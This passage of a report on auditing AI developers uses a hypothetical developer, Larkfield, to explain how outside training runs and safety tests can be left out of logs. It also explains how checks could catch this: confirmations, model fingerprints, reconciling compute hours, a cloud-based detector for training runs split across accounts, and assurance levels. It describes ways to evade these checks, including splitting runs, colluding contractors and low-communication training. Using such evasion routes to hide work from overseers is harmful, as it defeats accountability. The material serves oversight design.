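Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen when an auditor loses that control. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion of cash existed. Trustees supposedly held the money for Wirecard in accounts at two banks in the Philippines, and EY had received documents that appeared to confirm the balances. Both banks said the documents were false and Wirecard was not their customer. Within a week, Wirecard admitted the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

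The supposed accounts had earlier been at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard itself instead of asking that bank directly. A letter to the bank, sent to an address EY had looked up independently, would probably have exposed the fraud years earlier. International auditing standards already required auditors to control such requests themselves, so the fault lay in how EY applied them.

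Wirecard reported cash that didn't exist, whereas a developer would be hiding real AI work. The equivalent forgery for a log would be a letter, supposedly from a contractor, stating that it ran no other tests. Asking the contractor directly would protect an auditor against a forged letter, but not against a contractor that lies to keep a customer. An auditor also can't write to a contractor that nobody has mentioned.

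### Seven checks on outside AI work

The table applies these rules to a developer's log. Nobody seems to have published prices for such checks on AI work, so the costs in it are rough estimates.

| Check | Evidence | Cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed register of outside parties | A senior officer's list, with a statement that it is complete | Low after the first year | An officer who lies or doesn't know |
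| Confirmations | Written replies from cloud companies and contractors | Perhaps a day or two for each party | Unknown parties, or ones that lie |
| Payments and cloud credits | Ledger, invoices, statements of credits used | Low, since much of it already exists | Unpaid work, vague invoices |
| Staff and code access | Lists of who can open code, weights and results | Low to moderate | Shared accounts, copies held elsewhere |
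| Model lineage | Fingerprints of weights in use, matched to logged runs | High at first, then mostly automatic | Tests, and models nobody deploys |
| Opening inventory | An acquired team's models, data, test files and cloud bills | Weeks for each deal | Deals that leave the files with the seller |
| Reports from staff and contractors | What people saw | Low | Fear, confidentiality agreements |

Larkfield already has the list of parties it drew up when it set its boundary. A signature adds little evidence by itself, but it makes one person responsible for asking every department. A later claim to have forgotten would also be harder to believe.

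The auditor shouldn't choose whom to write to from that register alone, because it lists only parties that Larkfield has already named. Payment records and access lists are better sources. Picking suppliers at random isn't very effective either. Suppose 400 suppliers could have done AI work, and four of them did work that nobody logged. An auditor who writes to 40 at random has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching any of the four. The auditor should therefore write to every supplier that tests models or holds weights, and sample only the rest.

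The auditor might send Larkfield's evaluation contractor a blank form asking it to list every test it ran on any Larkfield model that year, with the date, the fingerprint of the model, and how it connected the network. If the contractor lists 14 tests and the log has 12, the auditor can ask about the other two. The fingerprint is needed because the two companies may use different names for the same model. The contract should let the contractor answer the auditor without asking Larkfield first.

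A cloud company can confirm how much computing each account used, but normally not what the work was. Its answer still helps find accounts missing from Larkfield's log.

Payment records would probably reveal the outside laboratory in the Larkfield example, because Larkfield advanced it $485 million, but a smaller arrangement could escape notice. A cloud company that invests in a developer may provide part of its investment as computing credits. Bank statements won't show how the developer used the credits, so the auditor should ask for a statement of their use. Two companies could also swap services without either paying. The related-parties standard treats free management services as a warning sign, and auditors should treat free tests or computing the same way. Not all free work is suspect, however, since government institutes also test models.

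Access records can identify people as well as companies. If an engineer on another firm's payroll can open L-3's code, the auditor should ask what that firm does for Larkfield. The auditor should ask the same about whoever receives weights at an unfamiliar address. Access records don't show what a partner does with a copy it already has.

To trace a model's lineage, the auditor first computes the fingerprint of the weights that customers are using. The log should contain a run that produced exactly those weights, and it should list the weights and data that each run started from. If nobody had logged the laboratory's part of L-3, Larkfield's first run on the model would start from weights that no recorded run had produced. This check is hard to evade for a model on sale, but it can't find a missing safety test, because testing a model doesn't change its weights.

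When Larkfield buys a start-up, it should list and fingerprint the start-up's models, datasets and test results on the day the deal closes, then compare the list with the start-up's cloud bills. A large bill in a month with no recorded training needs an explanation. In a licence-and-hire deal the start-up normally keeps its files, so the buyer needs a right in the licence to inspect them, or it will have to rely on the memories of the people it hires.

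People can report work that left no records. One of OpenAI's directors heard about Microsoft's unapproved test in India from an employee's chance remark after a meeting. Levi and colleagues explain that the Illinois law bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting violations, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But this protection covers only employees who deal with safety risks, so an engineer who ran an unlogged training job might not qualify. Larkfield could extend the same protection by contract to such engineers and to its contractors' staff.

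### Detecting a training run split among cloud accounts

A developer could also split a large training run among several cloud accounts, using too little compute on each to attract attention. Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to detect this in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. The term "structuring" comes from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid reports meant to catch money launderers.

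The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share basic measurements with each other or a regulator. The measurements are the number of operations, their speed, and the flow of data between machines, and nobody reads the customer's code or data.

The first algorithm sorts each job:

1. If the customer declares that the job is training, it counts as training.
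2. Otherwise the cloud company compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the data traffic between its machines with three limits.
3. A job over all three limits counts as training. One over some of them counts as "potentially training", and one under all of them drops out.

Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24 for a legal threshold of 10^26, so that pieces of a split run still show up.

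The second algorithm adds up one customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, it marks the customer for inspection.

The speed limit makes it hard to escape the check by splitting a run into successive pieces. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that training a frontier model beneath it would take three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. Running the pieces at the same time is faster, but they normally have to keep exchanging updates, which the cloud company can measure. A customer can add fake activity to disguise training, but the training still needs the same number of operations.

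The method would mark both Larkfield and the laboratory if each finished its part of L-3 in 100 days, although each stays below 10^26 operations in total. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years averages about 10^18 operations per second, and Larkfield and the laboratory would run at about six and eight times that speed. But the second algorithm examines one customer at a time, so it wouldn't show that the two were building the same model. An inspector would need the ownership and licence records to see that.

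The same limit of 10^18 operations per second would produce many false alarms. About a thousand Nvidia H100 chips at full speed reach it, and many companies now rent that many to run chatbots or train ordinary models. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, but many companies that can't afford it would still exceed this limit.

Seferis and Fist base their case for the method on its assumptions and did not test it on real or simulated cloud records. They say that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so a realistic trial would need the cloud companies' help. They also say that a developer could evade the method with training that needs almost no exchange of data, perhaps by training parts of a model separately and merging them. Experiments have cut this data exchange about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a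 billion parameters on four groups of eight chips. Seferis and Fist think that even after a 1,000-fold cut, the traffic would still be visible at frontier scale.

The method would miss work by a developer that owns its machines or rents them from a company that doesn't take part. Several large cloud companies build frontier models, so they would be reporting on their own work. Training methods also improve about threefold a year, according to estimates that Seferis and Fist cite, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limits.

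### Why AI work has no second entry

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears in at least two accounts. If Larkfield borrows $10 million, its bookkeeper records $10 million more cash and $10 million more debt. Recording only the cash would leave the books unbalanced. Omitting both entries would keep them balanced, but the bank statement would then show $10 million more than the books. Neither check detects a loan to another entity, which is why Chewco's borrowing never unbalanced Enron's accounts.

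Leaving a safety test out of a log creates no discrepancy, because the test has no matching entry elsewhere in the log and changes no running total that an outsider also keeps. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an unlogged copy doesn't show up as a shortage either.

Computing time is the nearest substitute, because a chip can do only so much work in an hour. Suppose, using invented figures, that Larkfield rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours.

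| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's part of L-3 | 34.7 |
| Smaller logged runs and tests | 2.5 |
| Running L-2 for customers | 3.6 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.6 |
| Unexplained | 0.8 |
| Total on the cloud company's bill | 43.2 |

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the unexplained hours could account for about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly 1% of the threshold for a frontier model, so those hours can't include a frontier training run. They could include a good deal of fine-tuning, and a few hundred safety tests would use too little compute to change the rounded total.

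Matching log entries would catch some of what a check of computing time misses. Under the related-parties standard, auditors check what companies in the same group owe one another as of the same date, because one company's claim should equal the other's debt. Similarly, whenever Larkfield sends out weights, it and the recipient could each log the transfer under the same number. The auditor would then look for numbers that appear in only one log. This fails if both sides agree to record nothing, but the payment between them may still be in the ledger, which uses double entry.

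### What each level of audit claims to detect

An auditor can apply these checks lightly or thoroughly, and readers of the audit need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Their dates are estimates from January 2026, and they describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it claims about deliberate deception | Feasible |
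|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Can't detect intentional concealment or undisclosed runs | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Can't detect long-running concealment, undisclosed runs or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detects most concealment, and large undisclosed runs if records of computing are good enough | Possibly early 2027 |
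| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Detects deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon. Even if every company followed that advice, auditors would still have to assume that the companies weren't deceiving them. AAL-2 auditors do read samples of training logs and compute allocation records, which should catch careless omissions.

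AAL-3 still can't detect extremely sophisticated deception in which several parties collude. This matters more for outside work than for internal work, because a company usually needs a contractor's help to hide the contractor's test. Hiding it would not take much sophistication, either. An AAL-3 auditor with access to the company's safety-related messages would probably find a bad result that the contractor had emailed to a manager, but would learn of one passed on by phone only if someone told them.

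The levels describe what an audit should achieve if it works as planned, and nobody has yet shown that an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit does. AAL-4 would rely on surprise inspections, rewards for people who report unaccounted computing, and tools that don't exist at this scale, including chips that can prove what they have computed.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the result applies to the whole company. A developer may also have research models, early versions for partners, fine-tuned versions for particular customers, and weights in a customer's data centre. An audit of L-3 alone could be accurate and still miss a riskier version of L-2 at the cloud partner. The auditor therefore needs a list of models that has been checked for completeness before choosing which to examine.

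Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Auditors checking for outside work should do the same when a partner refuses, without explanation, to answer a confirmation request, provided the report makes clear who refused.

### Illinois's audit from 2028

The Illinois law will be the first in the US to require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks its own safety framework.

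The Illinois General Assembly's text gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could slow down an auditor comparing hundreds of invoices with log entries.

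The law doesn't mention computing records, staff interviews or confirmations. An auditor could ask for them as reasonably necessary, and the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In US accounting, that phrase refers to the standards for financial audits, which include testing for completeness. It's unclear whether a court would read it that way for AI. The audit also covers compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports, which don't require a log. A contractor's missing test would matter mainly if the framework had called for it or if its absence made a published statement misleading.

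The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the audited company pay.

The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the audit covered, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Readers should therefore be able to see whether the auditor wrote to any outside parties, unless the developer redacts that part.

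The law doesn't require cloud partners or contractors to show the auditor their files or answer questions. Until it does, the auditor's access will depend on their contracts with Larkfield. Larkfield would do well to add a right of audit to each contract when it next renews it. The cloud partner may refuse, but the contractor probably won't, because it needs the business.
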